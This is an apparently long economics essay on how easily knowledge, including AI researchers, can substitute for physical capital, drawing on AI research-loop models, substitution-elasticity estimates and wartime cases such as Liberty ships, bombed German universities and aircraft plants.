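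β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. κ and δ measure how much existing ideas raise the effectiveness of compute and of AI researchers, and α and λ are the weights on the two inputs. If K and L are fixed, new ideas arrive in proportion to A raised to the power κα + δλ − β. Growth keeps accelerating if that power is above one.

This model responds to a fair criticism of CES functions, that they describe how inputs combine at one moment, whereas an explosion depends on what happens as ideas accumulate. But the formula multiplies compute by researchers, so it is a Cobb-Douglas function, which assumes that σ is one and thereby removes the ceiling. Nobody has measured δ, and it has no close historical parallel.

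If research effort is a CES function of experiments and AI researchers, a low σ slows the loop only to the extent that the compute needed per experiment falls more slowly than the compute needed per researcher. Suppose a better algorithm halves both. The company can then run twice as many experiments with twice as many researchers, and research effort doubles whether σ is 0.1 or 10. If the algorithm only doubles the number of researchers, effort rises by a third when σ is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal shares.

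If companies use every efficiency improvement to train more capable models at the same cost, and experiments must be as demanding as those models, the number of experiments doesn't rise. Forethought replies that frontier training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute for a decade, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is decent evidence against a σ of zero, but it is less convincing against a σ of 0.5 or 0.7, because the number of researchers also grew quickly and the additional researchers may have made up for part of the shortage.

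Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the strength of the whole loop without first settling the value of σ. On their rough calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, made research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's staff estimated that its Claude models had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points of progress, that is about 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high. The gain per point has probably been rising. Whether it keeps rising or falls once experiments are scarce will depend partly on σ.

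### Laboratories and scientists in general

Outside AI, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated σ between research capital and research labour in the United States from 1968 to 2019. They measured output by patent applications, and research labour by the hours of scientists, engineers, computer specialists and similar workers. They fitted a normalised CES function together with an equation for the two inputs' relative income, much as Klump and colleagues did for the whole economy.

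In the two versions that fit best, σ is 0.79 (standard error 0.02) and 0.76 (0.06). If those values are right, a country with half the research capital would need 1.5 to 1.8 times as many researchers to produce as many patents. With a quarter of the capital, it would need 2.6 to 4.9 times as many. The results differ partly because one version fixes capital's share of research income at a third and the other estimates it at 42 per cent.

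The small standard errors understate the uncertainty, because both versions let the efficiency of research capital rise and fall in a long wave. With simpler assumptions about technical change, the estimates run from 0.74 to 2.53, although those versions fit the data worse. Measuring output by productivity growth gives about 0.6 in the best-fitting versions, and counting only highly cited patents gives roughly 0.75 to 0.84. Growiec and colleagues conclude that researchers increasingly need better equipment to find ideas, and that ideas are not simply getting harder to find.

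Their data can't really support a conclusion about equipment. They give computing facilities and the Large Hadron Collider as examples of research capital, but they measure it by adding up past research and development investment. In the US accounts, that investment is spending on research itself, much of which is researchers' pay. The accounts record a new laboratory building under structures. A σ of 0.79 therefore mostly describes how well today's researchers can make up for a smaller stock of past research. The dismissals and bombing that German science departments suffered under the Nazis make it much easier to distinguish the effect of losing researchers from the effect of losing buildings.

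### From computing to factories

Even if the elasticity of 2.58 for research compute were right, it would not mean that engineers could replace half a country's furnaces. An AI company can test an idea on a small model and apply the answer to a large one. A washing-machine factory has to make full-sized machines, so, as Forethought notes, it has no equivalent of a smaller experiment and would gain much less from optimising every step.

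There is also much more scope to use computers more efficiently than furnaces. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. Steelmakers can't cut the furnace time for a tonne of steel by two-thirds every year, because the metal still has to melt.

AI models that do research also need the same chips as experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A country with few chips would therefore have fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments. A country with many chips but few steelworks faces a different problem, because running more AI engineers would not reduce its steelmaking capacity.

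The pessimistic estimate is no better a guide to industries such as shipbuilding. σ is near zero in the frontier version because experiments have to grow along with the models, but a shipyard that builds the same frigate every year has no such requirement. Its output depends on docks, cranes and welders, and neither estimate measures how well engineers or AI could replace those.

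## How does the answer change between months, years and decades?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, depends on how long a producer has to respond. A shipyard that loses one of its docks can't replace it with engineers within a month. Within a few years, it might learn to build hulls in large sections on open ground, so each ship spends less time in a dock. Most of the estimates so far don't apply to a single time horizon, because a regression on yearly data mixes quick responses to this year's prices with slow responses to prices from a decade ago.

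Substitution grows with time for four main reasons. Installed machines largely fix the proportions of inputs used with them, changing inputs quickly is expensive, production moves only slowly between firms, and firms need time to find or invent other techniques.

### Choosing a design and living with it

In 1959 the Norwegian economist Leif Johansen proposed a model in which a firm can choose among many designs for a new plant, but can't change the proportions of its inputs once the plant exists. Economists now call this putty-clay, since capital is soft before investment and hard afterwards. A company planning a paper mill can order a small machine with elaborate controls and a team of engineers to run it close to its limits, or a larger and cruder machine that needs less attention. Once the crude machine is installed, control engineers can do much less to improve its performance.

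In this model the σ of the whole economy rises as new plant replaces old. If firms replace a fraction δ of the stock each year, new plant makes up 1 − (1−δ)^t of it after t years. For a small change in relative prices,

σ after t years = σ(new)·[1 − (1−δ)^t] + σ(old)·(1−δ)^t.

If σ is zero for existing plant and one for new plant, the economy's σ is the share of plant that is new. In Jerbashian's work, traditional capital (machines and structures other than computers) depreciates by about 3.6 per cent a year, and intellectual property by about 24 per cent. The table uses these as replacement rates. Its last column shows output, as a multiple of its starting level, after a tenfold rise in the knowledge input. It assumes equal factor shares, a constant amount of physical capital, and new plants that each use ten times as much knowledge per machine as old ones.

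| Years | σ if firms replace 3.6% a year | σ if firms replace 24% a year | Output with ten times the knowledge, 3.6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 1.66 |
| 20 | 0.52 | nearly 1 | 2.12 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 3.16 |

At 3.6 per cent a year, the economy gets only about a sixth of the eventual gain in five years. In theory, it could gain faster by putting all the extra knowledge into the first new plants. Output would then rise by 53 per cent within a year, but each new machine would have about 250 times the usual amount of expertise behind it, and it's hard to see how most of that expertise could be used.

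The 3.6 per cent depreciation rate is an average over buildings, which last for decades, and shorter-lived machines. *The Rise of Intangible Capital and the Macroeconomic Implications* (Chiavari and Goraya, 2019) uses 7 per cent for the tangible capital of listed American firms, and at that rate σ would reach 0.30 after five years. Depreciation also measures loss of value, and a mill that has lost most of its value may still be running. A country short of machines has more reason to keep its old ones, so plant may turn over most slowly when substitution would be most useful. Fast growth raises the share of capital that is new. If the capital stock grows by 5 per cent a year and depreciates at 3.6 per cent, about 35 per cent of it is new after five years, compared with 17 per cent without growth.

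The column for 24 per cent would apply if software were what made a plant rigid, as it sometimes is. If a machine tool wastes time because of its cutting program, the owner can change the program and keep the tool. Real plants are therefore a little less rigid than Johansen's, and some probably become less rigid as software controls more of what they do.

### Paying to hurry

Even a firm with flexible machines would not change its inputs overnight. New equipment interrupts production while fitters install it, and new staff take up the time of those who train them. Economists often represent these adjustment costs as

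cost = (γ/2)·(x/K)²·K,

where x is the year's investment, K is the existing stock and γ measures how expensive it is to hurry. A firm that adds 40 per cent to its stock in one year pays about four times as much in adjustment costs as one that adds 10 per cent of the original stock in each of four years. Firms therefore tend to spread a large change over several years, and their measured response to a new price is small at first.

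Unlike the limits of a badly designed mill, this delay shrinks when someone pays for speed, as governments have in wartime. But speed can cost far more than a firm's ordinary accounts suggest. *Dynamic Factor Demands Under Rational Expectations* estimated adjustment costs from aggregate data for US manufacturing and found that they were a small fraction of total spending but large on the margin. Both can be true because, under the formula, steady replacement of worn-out machines costs little, but each additional machine in the same year costs more to absorb than the one before.

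The same study treats blue-collar workers as the input a firm can change freely, and white-collar workers, equipment and structures as costly to adjust. So even in a model built for ordinary manufacturing, some of the knowledge adjusts slowly.

### Other firms and other techniques

Production also takes time to move between firms, because customers have contracts and rival plants may have no spare capacity. In the earlier example of two plants, one far more reliant on machines than the other, Oberfield and Raval's formula gave an economy-wide σ of one. If at first σ within each plant is 0.1 instead of 0.4, and a 1 per cent price rise reduces a plant's sales by 1 per cent instead of 4, the economy-wide σ is 0.25.

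In 1955, Hendrik Houthakker modelled such movement between producers. He assumed that each producer uses its inputs in fixed proportions, so each has a σ of zero. When prices change, some producers can no longer cover their costs and stop, while others start. If the producers' input requirements follow a Pareto distribution, the economy as a whole behaves like a Cobb-Douglas function, with a σ of one.

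Charles Jones obtained a similar result in 2005 from a different story, in which people discover techniques and each firm picks the best one for the inputs it has. A simple version needs only two equations. Suppose that with any given technique, knowledge (C) and physical capital (K) work in fixed proportions:

Y = min(B_K·K, B_C·C).

B_K is output per machine and B_C is output per unit of knowledge. Suppose also that the known techniques form a menu on which a higher B_K always comes with a lower B_C:

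B_K^β·B_C^(1−β) = N.

N describes how good the whole menu is. A sensible firm picks a technique that leaves neither input idle, so B_K is Y/K and B_C is Y/C. Putting those into the second equation gives

Y = N·K^β·C^(1−β).

This is the Cobb-Douglas function again. If β is one half, a machine shop with half the tools and twice the engineers can produce as much as before, but only by switching to a technique that makes twice as many parts per tool and uses twice as much engineering per part. Until it switches, σ is zero and the extra engineers do not raise output.

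In 2019, Miguel León-Ledesma and Mathan Satchi added the cost of switching techniques. In their model, σ between capital and labour is below one in the short run and reaches one in the long run, provided the menu has the shape just described. That condition is strong, because it means there is always another technique that gets more output per machine for the same percentage sacrifice in output per worker. If no technique can get more than three times the present output from a furnace, output per furnace can't more than triple even in the long run, however many engineers there are.

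### Months: when the parts stopped coming

The best measurement over a few months comes from the earthquake and tsunami that struck the Tōhoku region of Japan on 11 March 2011. Japanese manufacturing output fell by about 15 percentage points within a month. Factories in the United States that relied on Japanese parts suddenly ran short of them, for reasons unrelated to American demand or technology.

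Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, tracked these factories using confidential US census and customs records. They focused on the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies, for which parts and materials from Japan made up 22 per cent of input costs on average, compared with 1 per cent for other firms. The subsidiaries' output fell by about the same percentage as their imports, without a lag.

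A one-for-one fall suggests a σ of zero only if the firms kept their other inputs. A firm that halves all its inputs halves its output whatever σ is. Boehm and colleagues found little change in the firms' American workforce, which partly meets this condition. They then fitted a full production function, using the six months before March 2011 to work out each firm's productivity and normal mix of inputs. For the six months after March, they searched for the elasticities that best predicted output from the inputs each firm received. This method doesn't require firms to have chosen the best mix, which few could have done after an earthquake.

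For the Japanese subsidiaries, σ was 0.2 between Japanese materials and materials from elsewhere, and 0.03 between all materials and a bundle of capital and labour. Other firms also had a very low σ between materials and that bundle, but their σ between Japanese and other materials was higher, at 0.42 to 0.62.

The difference between 0.2 and 0.6 is large in practice. Suppose Japanese parts account for 30 per cent of a firm's materials and half of them don't arrive. At a σ of 0.2, the firm's effective supply of materials drops to 65 per cent of normal, and unlimited parts from other countries would raise it only to 68 per cent. At 0.6, the supply drops to 78 per cent, and the firm could make up the whole loss with about one and a half times the usual amount of other parts. Boehm and colleagues think the subsidiaries were less flexible because they bought specialised parts from their parent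 companies. Both groups had the same six months, so time is evidently not the only thing that affects how easily firms can substitute.

Monthly output figures don't exist for most of these firms, so the study used their exports to Canada and Mexico as a proxy. Carmakers do have monthly production figures, and production at the Japanese-owned plants fell by 59 per cent at its lowest point, close to the 53 per cent fall in the export measure for Japanese subsidiaries in general. A bigger problem is that the study offers few examples of firms that tried to make up for the loss with more of something else. The subsidiaries also cut their imports from other countries, as one would expect if they couldn't use other parts without the Japanese ones. Everybody also expected Japanese production to recover. Few managers would redesign a car to avoid a part that was due back by the autumn, so the same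 six months might have produced more substitution if the loss had looked permanent.

The 0.03 estimate applies to knowledge and physical capital only by analogy, because parts are neither and the estimate groups engineers with machines. It does give some idea of how rigid a modern factory can be over half a year, even while it still employs its engineers.

### Decades: slow prices and new inventions

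To estimate substitution over long periods, researchers must separate lasting price changes from temporary ones. A firm won't rebuild its plant because interest rates jumped for a year, so a regression that treats this jump like a permanent rise will show very little substitution. Chirinko and Mallick (2017), in *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, dealt with this by applying a low-pass filter to panel data, which follow the same units over many years. The filter removes short-lived fluctuations and keeps the slow movements, which should show how input ratios respond once firms have had time to adjust.

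Their preferred estimate of σ between capital and labour is 0.40. Standard methods that leave in short-lived fluctuations gave estimates 40 to 70 per cent lower, or roughly 0.12 to 0.24. In a CES function with equal shares and fixed capital, unlimited labour could raise output by 59 per cent if σ is 0.40, and by 10 to 24 per cent at the lower estimates.

So σ rises with the horizon but stays well below one, the value that Houthakker's and Jones's models produce. Perhaps firms have fewer techniques to choose from than the theory assumes. Or part of the long-run response may be invention, which most regressions count as technical change rather than substitution.

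That accounting can matter a lot for energy. John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson studied fossil fuel in the United States in "Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity" (2021) and found a very low short-run σ between energy and a combination of capital and labour. They also found that energy-saving technical change began to grow quickly with the oil shocks of the 1970s, and concluded that energy is fairly easy to replace in the long run.

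Suppose that σ between energy and other inputs is zero at any moment, but that when the price of energy doubles, researchers respond by improving energy efficiency by an extra 2 per cent a year. After one year, energy use per unit of output has hardly changed. After five years, the apparent σ is 0.14. After 20 years, the economy uses a third less energy for the same output, and the apparent σ is 0.57.

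An estimate of σ should exclude that inventive response if the question is how inputs combine at a given moment. But the response should count if the question is whether knowledge can make up for scarce machines over 20 years, because invention is one way to use knowledge. The study is still only an analogy, and perhaps a generous one, because engines can become more fuel-efficient for decades before they near a physical limit, and it isn't obvious that rolling mills have as much room to improve.

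### The missing middle

A rapid rise in AI capability would matter most in the years between the six months after the earthquake and the slow movements that Chirinko and Mallick studied. Economists can study this period with models that include adjustment costs. Mohnen, Nadiri and Prucha (1986), in *R&D, Production Structure and Rates of Return*, modelled manufacturing in the United States, Japan and Germany with two inputs that firms can vary immediately, labour and materials, and two that they can change only gradually, physical capital and research and development (R&D). Firms in the model plan ahead to keep costs down over many periods, including the costs of adjusting capital and R&D.

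A model like this gives a different response at each horizon. In the short run the stocks of capital and research are fixed, so a firm can change only its labour and materials. Later both stocks move part of the way to their new levels, and in the long run they reach them. The model is also non-separable, meaning that how fast a firm builds up one stock can depend on how much it has of the other. For instance, a firm without enough laboratories might put off expanding its research.

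In this example with invented numbers, the measured σ rises as firms have more time to adjust. Suppose the price of machines rises by 10 per cent, and in the long run firms use 4 per cent fewer machines and 1 per cent more research. The ratio of research to machines rises by about 5 per cent, so the long-run σ is 0.5 (on the Morishima definition). If each year firms close 20 per cent of the remaining gap to the long-run level for machines and 30 per cent for research, the measured σ is 0.11 after one year and 0.35 after five. An economist with data on one-year changes would conclude that research and machines hardly replace each other.

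Of the studies that report results by horizon, Mohnen and colleagues come closest to comparing knowledge with physical capital, because they include R&D as an input alongside physical capital. But responses of this kind measure how much of each input firms buy after a price or output change, and converting them into σ takes further steps. The article also dates from 1986, before most factories had much software. *Dynamic Factor Demand Models, Productivity Measurement, and Rates of Return* applied the same approach to the Bell System, the former American telephone monopoly, and reported short-, intermediate- and long-run responses to prices and output for labour, materials, capital and R&D. Results from a telephone network may not apply to a steelworks, but this is one of the few cases with estimates for both research and equipment at several horizons.

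There is more annual evidence on ordinary materials. *Heterogeneity in Sectoral Production and the Macro Effect of Sectoral Shocks* (Gosselin, 2025) estimates σ between the goods and services that 66 American industries bought from each other from 1997 to 2023, using year-to-year changes in how they divided their spending. The estimates are below one in every industry and every year. They also vary a good deal from year to year within the same industry, so it would be a mistake to assume that σ rises smoothly with the time firms have to adjust. It may depend just as much on which shortage a firm faces and what it can buy that year.

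For skilled labour, the estimate closest to the five-year horizon comes from Berlingieri and colleagues, who compared changes in French firms over five years and found a σ of 1.08 between equipment and high-skilled workers. This is hard to reconcile with the putty-clay model, which assumes that old equipment allows no substitution. If firms replace 15 per cent of their equipment each year, σ for new equipment would have to be almost 2 to produce that estimate. Old machines probably allow some substitution, and some of the apparent substitution probably comes from firms buying finished components from other firms.

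| Study | Horizon | Pair compared | σ | Knowledge input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm and colleagues | 6 months | Materials and (capital + labour), Japanese subsidiaries | 0.03 | No, analogy |
| Boehm and colleagues | 6 months | Japanese and other materials | 0.2 to 0.62 | No, analogy |
| Gosselin | Year to year | Different purchased inputs | Below 1 | No, analogy |
| Berlingieri and colleagues | 5 years | Equipment and high-skilled labour | About 1.1 | Yes, skilled labour |
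| Chirinko and Mallick | Long run | Capital and all labour | 0.40 | Only in part |
| Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson | Short run | Energy and (capital + labour) | Very low | No, analogy |

None of these studies tracks σ between a knowledge input and physical capital over one, three and five years. There seems to be no estimate for software and other intangible capital at any of those horizons, and there is none for AI cognition at any horizon. Anyone who needs such a number has to interpolate, and the results from the putty-clay arithmetic and the French firms differ by a factor of about six.

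### When knowledge is the slow input

The investment records of listed American firms suggest that intangible capital is harder to adjust than physical capital, even though software is easy to copy and a press may take a year to arrive.

Chiavari and Goraya compared how firms invested in tangible and intangible capital during the 1980s, measuring intangible capital as accumulated R&D plus purchased intangible assets such as software. Intangible investment came in large bursts. In 76 per cent of cases it exceeded a fifth of the existing stock in a single year, compared with 19 per cent for tangible capital. It was also more persistent, with a correlation of 0.31 between one year's investment rate and the next, compared with 0.09 for tangible capital.

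Economists usually interpret bursts of investment as a sign of fixed costs, which make small projects not worthwhile, and persistent investment as a sign that investing quickly is expensive. Chiavari and Goraya fitted a model to these patterns. In its adjustment-cost formula, γ, which reflects the cost of investing quickly, is 0.700 for intangible capital and 0.058 for tangible capital. The model also includes a fixed cost in any year with investment, equal to 4.4 per cent of the existing stock for intangibles and 3.6 per cent for tangibles.

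With those values, a firm has to invest £129 million to double £100 million of intangible capital within a year, because the old stock depreciates by £29 million. It also pays £63 million in adjustment costs. Doubling £100 million of tangible capital takes £107 million of investment and only about £7 million in adjustment costs.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Intangibles lose value so quickly that in many years a firm needs to invest more than a fifth of its stock just to maintain it, which would count as a burst. Chiavari and Goraya report that intangible investment still comes in more bursts when they raise the threshold. Their model reproduces only part of the pattern, with bursts in 56 per cent of cases for intangibles. The production function is Cobb-Douglas, so σ is one by assumption, and the study provides evidence only about speed, not about how well software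 replaces machines.

However, a separate test supports the same conclusion. A firm that becomes more productive should want more of every kind of capital. If it can get that capital easily, the return on an extra unit soon falls back to normal. Chiavari and Goraya found that a 1 per cent rise in productivity was associated with a 1.27 per cent higher return on intangible capital and a 1.01 per cent higher return on tangible capital. Firms apparently took longer to get the intangible capital they wanted than the tangible capital.

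The likely reasons are long set-up times, retraining and a limit on how many new specialists a firm can absorb at once. Chiavari and Goraya cite case studies of company-wide ordering and accounting systems for the first two, and other research for the third. A firm can buy such a system quickly, but it then has to move its records and change who does what. A factory that adopts AI to schedule its machines would avoid the years it takes to train an engineer, but it would still have to connect the AI to the machines, check its plans and persuade the foremen to follow them. These costs may fall as AI systems learn to do more of this work themselves. For now, the 1980s figures are a reason not to assume the costs are zero.

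### Could AI shorten the long run?

If substitution takes a long time because people are slow to invent and choose techniques, AI that designs techniques faster should speed it up. In Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson's account, energy became easier to replace because inventors worked on the problem. Inventors are usually scarce, so having more of them work on fuel economy leaves fewer for other problems. A large supply of AI researchers would ease that trade-off, and could simultaneously look for ways to use fewer furnaces, presses and docks.

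How much faster invention would help within five years depends on how quickly firms can put the invention to use. Suppose a new process takes five years to develop, and the first plant that uses it takes another two and a half years for permits, construction and delivery of machines. From then on, firms convert 3.6 per cent of their remaining old plant each year. No plant uses the process after five years, and 9 per cent does after ten. If AI cuts the development time to six months, those figures rise to 7 per cent and 23 per cent. That is a big improvement at ten years, but it might hardly be noticeable in a contest decided within five. Also halving the time for permits, construction and delivery would raise the five-year figure only to about 11 per cent, because the main obstacle would then be the slow replacement of old plant.

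AI would shorten some of these delays more than others. It could draft a permit application in an afternoon, but public consultation lasts as long as the law requires, and a court case can last longer. Better planning could keep building crews from waiting for each other, but concrete would still need time to harden. Delivery of machines may be the hardest delay to shorten. A toolmaker with a full order book has to expand its plant before it can supply anyone faster, and it needs machine tools to expand. Simulation can replace some testing, but a new alloy for a turbine blade still has to spend a long time hot and under load before an airline will trust it.

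Gains from existing machines would arrive much sooner. If an AI system redesigns a bracket so that it needs 20 per cent less machine time, ten tools can do the work of twelve and a half, perhaps within weeks. The possible gain depends on how much machine time is wasted now. A job shop that makes small batches may waste a great deal, while a blast furnace that already runs day and night near its design limit has much less room for improvement.

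## What happened when wars and sudden demand changed people and plant at different rates?

There is little evidence on the period between one and ten years, and some of it comes from wars. A war can remove a laboratory's scientists or multiply orders for aircraft far faster than prices change in peacetime.

Economists can estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution, from a war or a surge in demand only if it changed the ratio of knowledge to physical capital without changing methods of production. Few wartime events did this. Some show only how much output a producer loses when it loses one input. In others, output rose because better methods raised productivity, not because producers substituted one input for the other.

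### Science departments that lost people or buildings

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and from 1938 it did the same in Austria. A few years later Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings. The dismissals and the bombing often affected different universities. Göttingen lost many of its best mathematicians and physicists, but bombs did little damage to the town.

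In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used these events to compare the scientific output of departments with large and small losses of each kind. The comparison is persuasive because neither loss depended on how promising a department's research was. Officials dismissed people for their ancestry or politics, and bomber crews aimed at cities.

Dismissals that removed 10 per cent of a department's human capital lowered its output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varied) in the short run. Bombing that destroyed 10 per cent of its physical capital lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter as much. The effect of the bombing then disappeared, but the effect of the dismissals was still visible in 1980, partly because eminent scientists attract other good scientists, so departments that lost them made weaker appointments afterwards.

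Waldinger's two effects each measure how output responds to a change in one input, so they fix the weights in a CES function but not its σ, and they don't show whether scientists can do without laboratories. For a small loss of either input, the percentage fall in output is that input's share times the percentage lost, whatever σ is. If we treat the two effects as percentages of output, their ratio of four to one gives scientists a weight of about 0.8 and buildings 0.2. With those weights, a department that lost half its buildings would need 15 per cent more scientists to maintain its output if σ is 2, and 33 per cent more if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0.2, no number of scientists would be enough.

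Departments that lost both scientists and buildings could in principle help to estimate σ. With the same weights, losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduces an undamaged department's output by about 8 per cent. In a department that has already lost half its buildings, the reduction is 6.9 per cent if σ is 0.5 and 8.5 per cent if σ is 2. A difference that small would be very hard to detect in the publication records of German universities in the 1940s.

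The fading of the bombing effect is also weak evidence that expertise substituted for laboratories, because universities replaced the old laboratories with new ones. A state with money and builders can do that sooner than it can train another generation of leading physicists. Waldinger's results are therefore strong evidence that lost expertise was harder to rebuild than lost laboratories, but not that expertise could replace a laboratory that nobody rebuilt.

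The effects of losing people and losing buildings are even harder to separate in more recent wars. In *War and Science in Ukraine*, Ganguli and Waldinger report that Ukrainian scientists published about 10 per cent fewer papers after the Russian invasion. Bombardment had damaged 22 per cent of the top universities, and about 5 per cent of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. Collaborations with Russian scientists had also fallen by more than 40 per cent, so the drop in papers can't be attributed to people or buildings alone.

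### Liberty ships

American shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a single standard design, between 1941 and 1945. Early ships took more than a million hours of labour each, but by 1943 the yards needed roughly half that. The first, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days from keel-laying to delivery, while six weeks was normal two years later.

Economists made this the classic example of learning by doing, in which producers become more efficient through experience. If experience were the whole explanation, know-how alone would have let the same slipways deliver several times as many ships, which would be encouraging for anyone short of shipyards.

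The yards did not stay the same, however. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used records in the US National Archives to assemble new data on investment in the yards and the quality of the ships. His estimates of the rate of learning were sensitive to including the capital data, and extra capital explains a large part of the growth in labour productivity. He also found that the yards gained some of their speed at the expense of quality. Some of the welded hulls cracked at sea, and a few ships broke in two.

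The size of the gain attributed to learning depends on σ. Suppose, using invented numbers, that hours per ship halve, equipment per hour of labour quadruples, and capital's share of income is a third. If σ is one, the extra equipment alone raises output per hour by 59 per cent, and learning adds a further 26 per cent. If σ is 0.5, equipment adds 33 per cent and learning a further 50 per cent. Economists therefore can't estimate σ from the shipyard records, because they have to assume a value for it before dividing up the gain. The records show a shift in productivity, of uncertain size, at yards that were constantly expanding.

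The slipways are a partial exception. Yards made up for a shortage of them by welding together large sections of hull elsewhere, but this required heavy cranes and a lot of open ground. Engineers worked out how to do it, but much of the change was one kind of physical capital replacing another.

The usual example of a plant that did stay fixed is a peacetime one, the Horndal ironworks in Sweden. It had no significant new investment for 15 years, yet output per hour of labour rose by about 2 per cent a year, which adds up to 10 per cent after five years and 35 per cent after 15. Even this may overstate the extra iron a country short of ironworks could expect, because output per hour also rises when a works makes the same amount of iron with fewer people.

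### Aircraft plants near capacity

The records of wartime aircraft plants are much better. American manufacturers had to report every month how many hours of work went into the last aircraft they delivered, and every quarter how much floor space they were using. Ilzetzki (2023) digitised many of these reports for *Learning by Necessity*. The digitised reports cover 61 plants and 83 models, in 204 combinations that he calls production lines.

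Between early 1942 and the peak of production, hours worked and floor space both grew about 2.5-fold, while the number of aircraft produced grew about 3.5-fold. The same amount of labour and floor space was therefore producing 35 to 40 per cent more aircraft. The improvement was far larger when measured by weight, because the aircraft were getting bigger.

Labour and capital grew in almost the same proportion, so this calculation does not depend on σ and can't be used to estimate it.

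Ilzetzki wanted to know whether demand had caused the gain. A simple correlation isn't enough to establish this, because the military gave more orders to plants it expected to fill them. When he ran the usual learning-by-doing regression on his data, he found that production lines with more accumulated experience had also been more productive in the preceding twelve months. Some of what economists had taken for learning was probably the government choosing plants that were already more productive, and the same problem may affect the older studies of shipyards.

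To solve this, he used the fact that events at the front, rather than a particular factory's productivity, determined whether the air force wanted more bombers or more fighters. He predicted each line's production from the national output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants. Bomber lines, for example, received a surge of orders in 1943, after American planners had decided to rely heavily on bombing. He then compared how productivity changed on lines with larger and smaller predicted surges.

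A 1 per cent rise in demand for aircraft increased output per hour by about a third of a per cent within a year. Total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, rose by a similar amount, even after adjusting for longer shifts and investment in equipment. A plant that received an order for 10 per cent more aircraft therefore got about 3 per cent more out of the workers and floor space it already had. The rest had to come from more workers, more space or longer hours.

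At plants that had been using their capital most intensively at the start of the war, output per hour rose about 60 per cent more than at other plants, and total factor productivity rose twice as much. Ilzetzki calls this learning by necessity. A plant with idle machines can meet a new order by switching them on, but a plant already running extra shifts has a much stronger reason to find a better method.

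He identifies three things the plants did. They replaced craft methods, in which each aircraft was practically handmade, with production lines and interchangeable parts. They sent work out to feeder plants, and the busiest plants moved about 10 per cent of their production hours there within six months of a surge in demand. They also tried to reduce absenteeism and turnover.

Only the change of methods is clearly a case of knowledge getting more from a fixed plant, and even that required new equipment. Better attendance adds labour, and outsourcing uses somebody else's building. Outsourcing may also make the figures look better than they should, because the reported hours include work done on parts elsewhere, while the floor space seems to be that of the main plant alone.

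The new methods also relied on existing knowledge. Car makers had used production lines for decades, and aircraft companies hired some of their managers. The aircraft companies had stuck to craft methods because production lines were too expensive for the handful of aircraft they sold in peacetime. The war brought larger orders. Even an adviser with perfect knowledge of mass production would have made little difference to these companies in 1938.

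In the appendix to the version published in the *American Economic Review*, Ilzetzki (2024) shows that the estimated effect falls from a third of a per cent to below a tenth of a per cent without the prediction from military strategy. He had suggested earlier that officials sometimes steered orders towards places with spare workers, which would hide part of the true effect. That is plausible, but the larger estimate still depends heavily on one statistical device. The finding about busy plants is even less certain. Busy plants also tended to be older, and when he allows for age, the strategic prediction becomes weak, with an F-statistic (a measure of how well it predicts demand) of only 3, where economists usually want at least 10.

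The industry also had unusual room for improvement, since the average plant dated from 1934 and most had never made aircraft in large numbers. The response should be smaller in long-established industries.

Ilzetzki assumes that σ between floor space and labour is one, because he calculates total factor productivity from a Cobb-Douglas function. He estimates a shift in productivity, which is still useful for judging how far a small industrial base can stretch. It suggests that a busy plant under pressure can raise productivity within a year without waiting for new buildings, although the gains cover only part of the extra demand.

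Two facts in the same records count against relying on knowledge alone. First, spending on structures became usable floor space after about nine months, so a rival with a large construction industry can add plant well within a three-year contest. Second, plants had the simpler option of running their existing machines for longer. The typical plant operated for about 35 per cent of the hours in a week before the war and 52 per cent by the end of 1942, which raised machine hours by nearly half. But the extra shifts needed people, most of them in manual jobs.

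### Did knowledge rebuild West Germany and Japan?

Most of the factories in West Germany and Japan survived the Second World War, which undermines the usual account that both countries lost their factories and recovered quickly because their engineers, managers and skilled workers survived. If that account were accurate, it would be the best available evidence that knowledge can replace physical capital across a whole economy.

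In the 1950s the German economist Rolf Krengel estimated that war damage in the area that became West Germany destroyed industrial capital equivalent to about 17 per cent of the 1936 stock. But German industry had invested so heavily during rearmament and the war that the stock in 1945 was still about a fifth larger than in 1936. The Allies later dismantled some factories, and others wore out, yet in 1948 the stock remained around 11 per cent above its 1936 level. Surveyors sent by the American government after the surrender found that bombing, which wrecks roofs much more easily than machines, had damaged or destroyed only about 6.5 per cent of Germany's machine tools.

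Industrial production in 1946 was about a third of its 1936 level. The loss of machines can't explain such a large fall. Even if machines and workers could only be used in fixed proportions, and no wartime investment had offset the damage, losing 17 per cent of the capital would have lowered output by only 17 per cent.

The more immediate problems were transport, coal and money. Bombing had cut railways and blocked canals with fallen bridges, so coal could not reach the factories. The Ruhr mines produced less than half as much coal in 1946 as before the war, partly because miners were short of food and housing. The economic historian Tamás Vonyó has also stressed the loss of urban housing, which kept workers in the countryside while usable factories were short of labour. Firms had good reason to hoard or barter their products while price controls remained and the old currency bought little.

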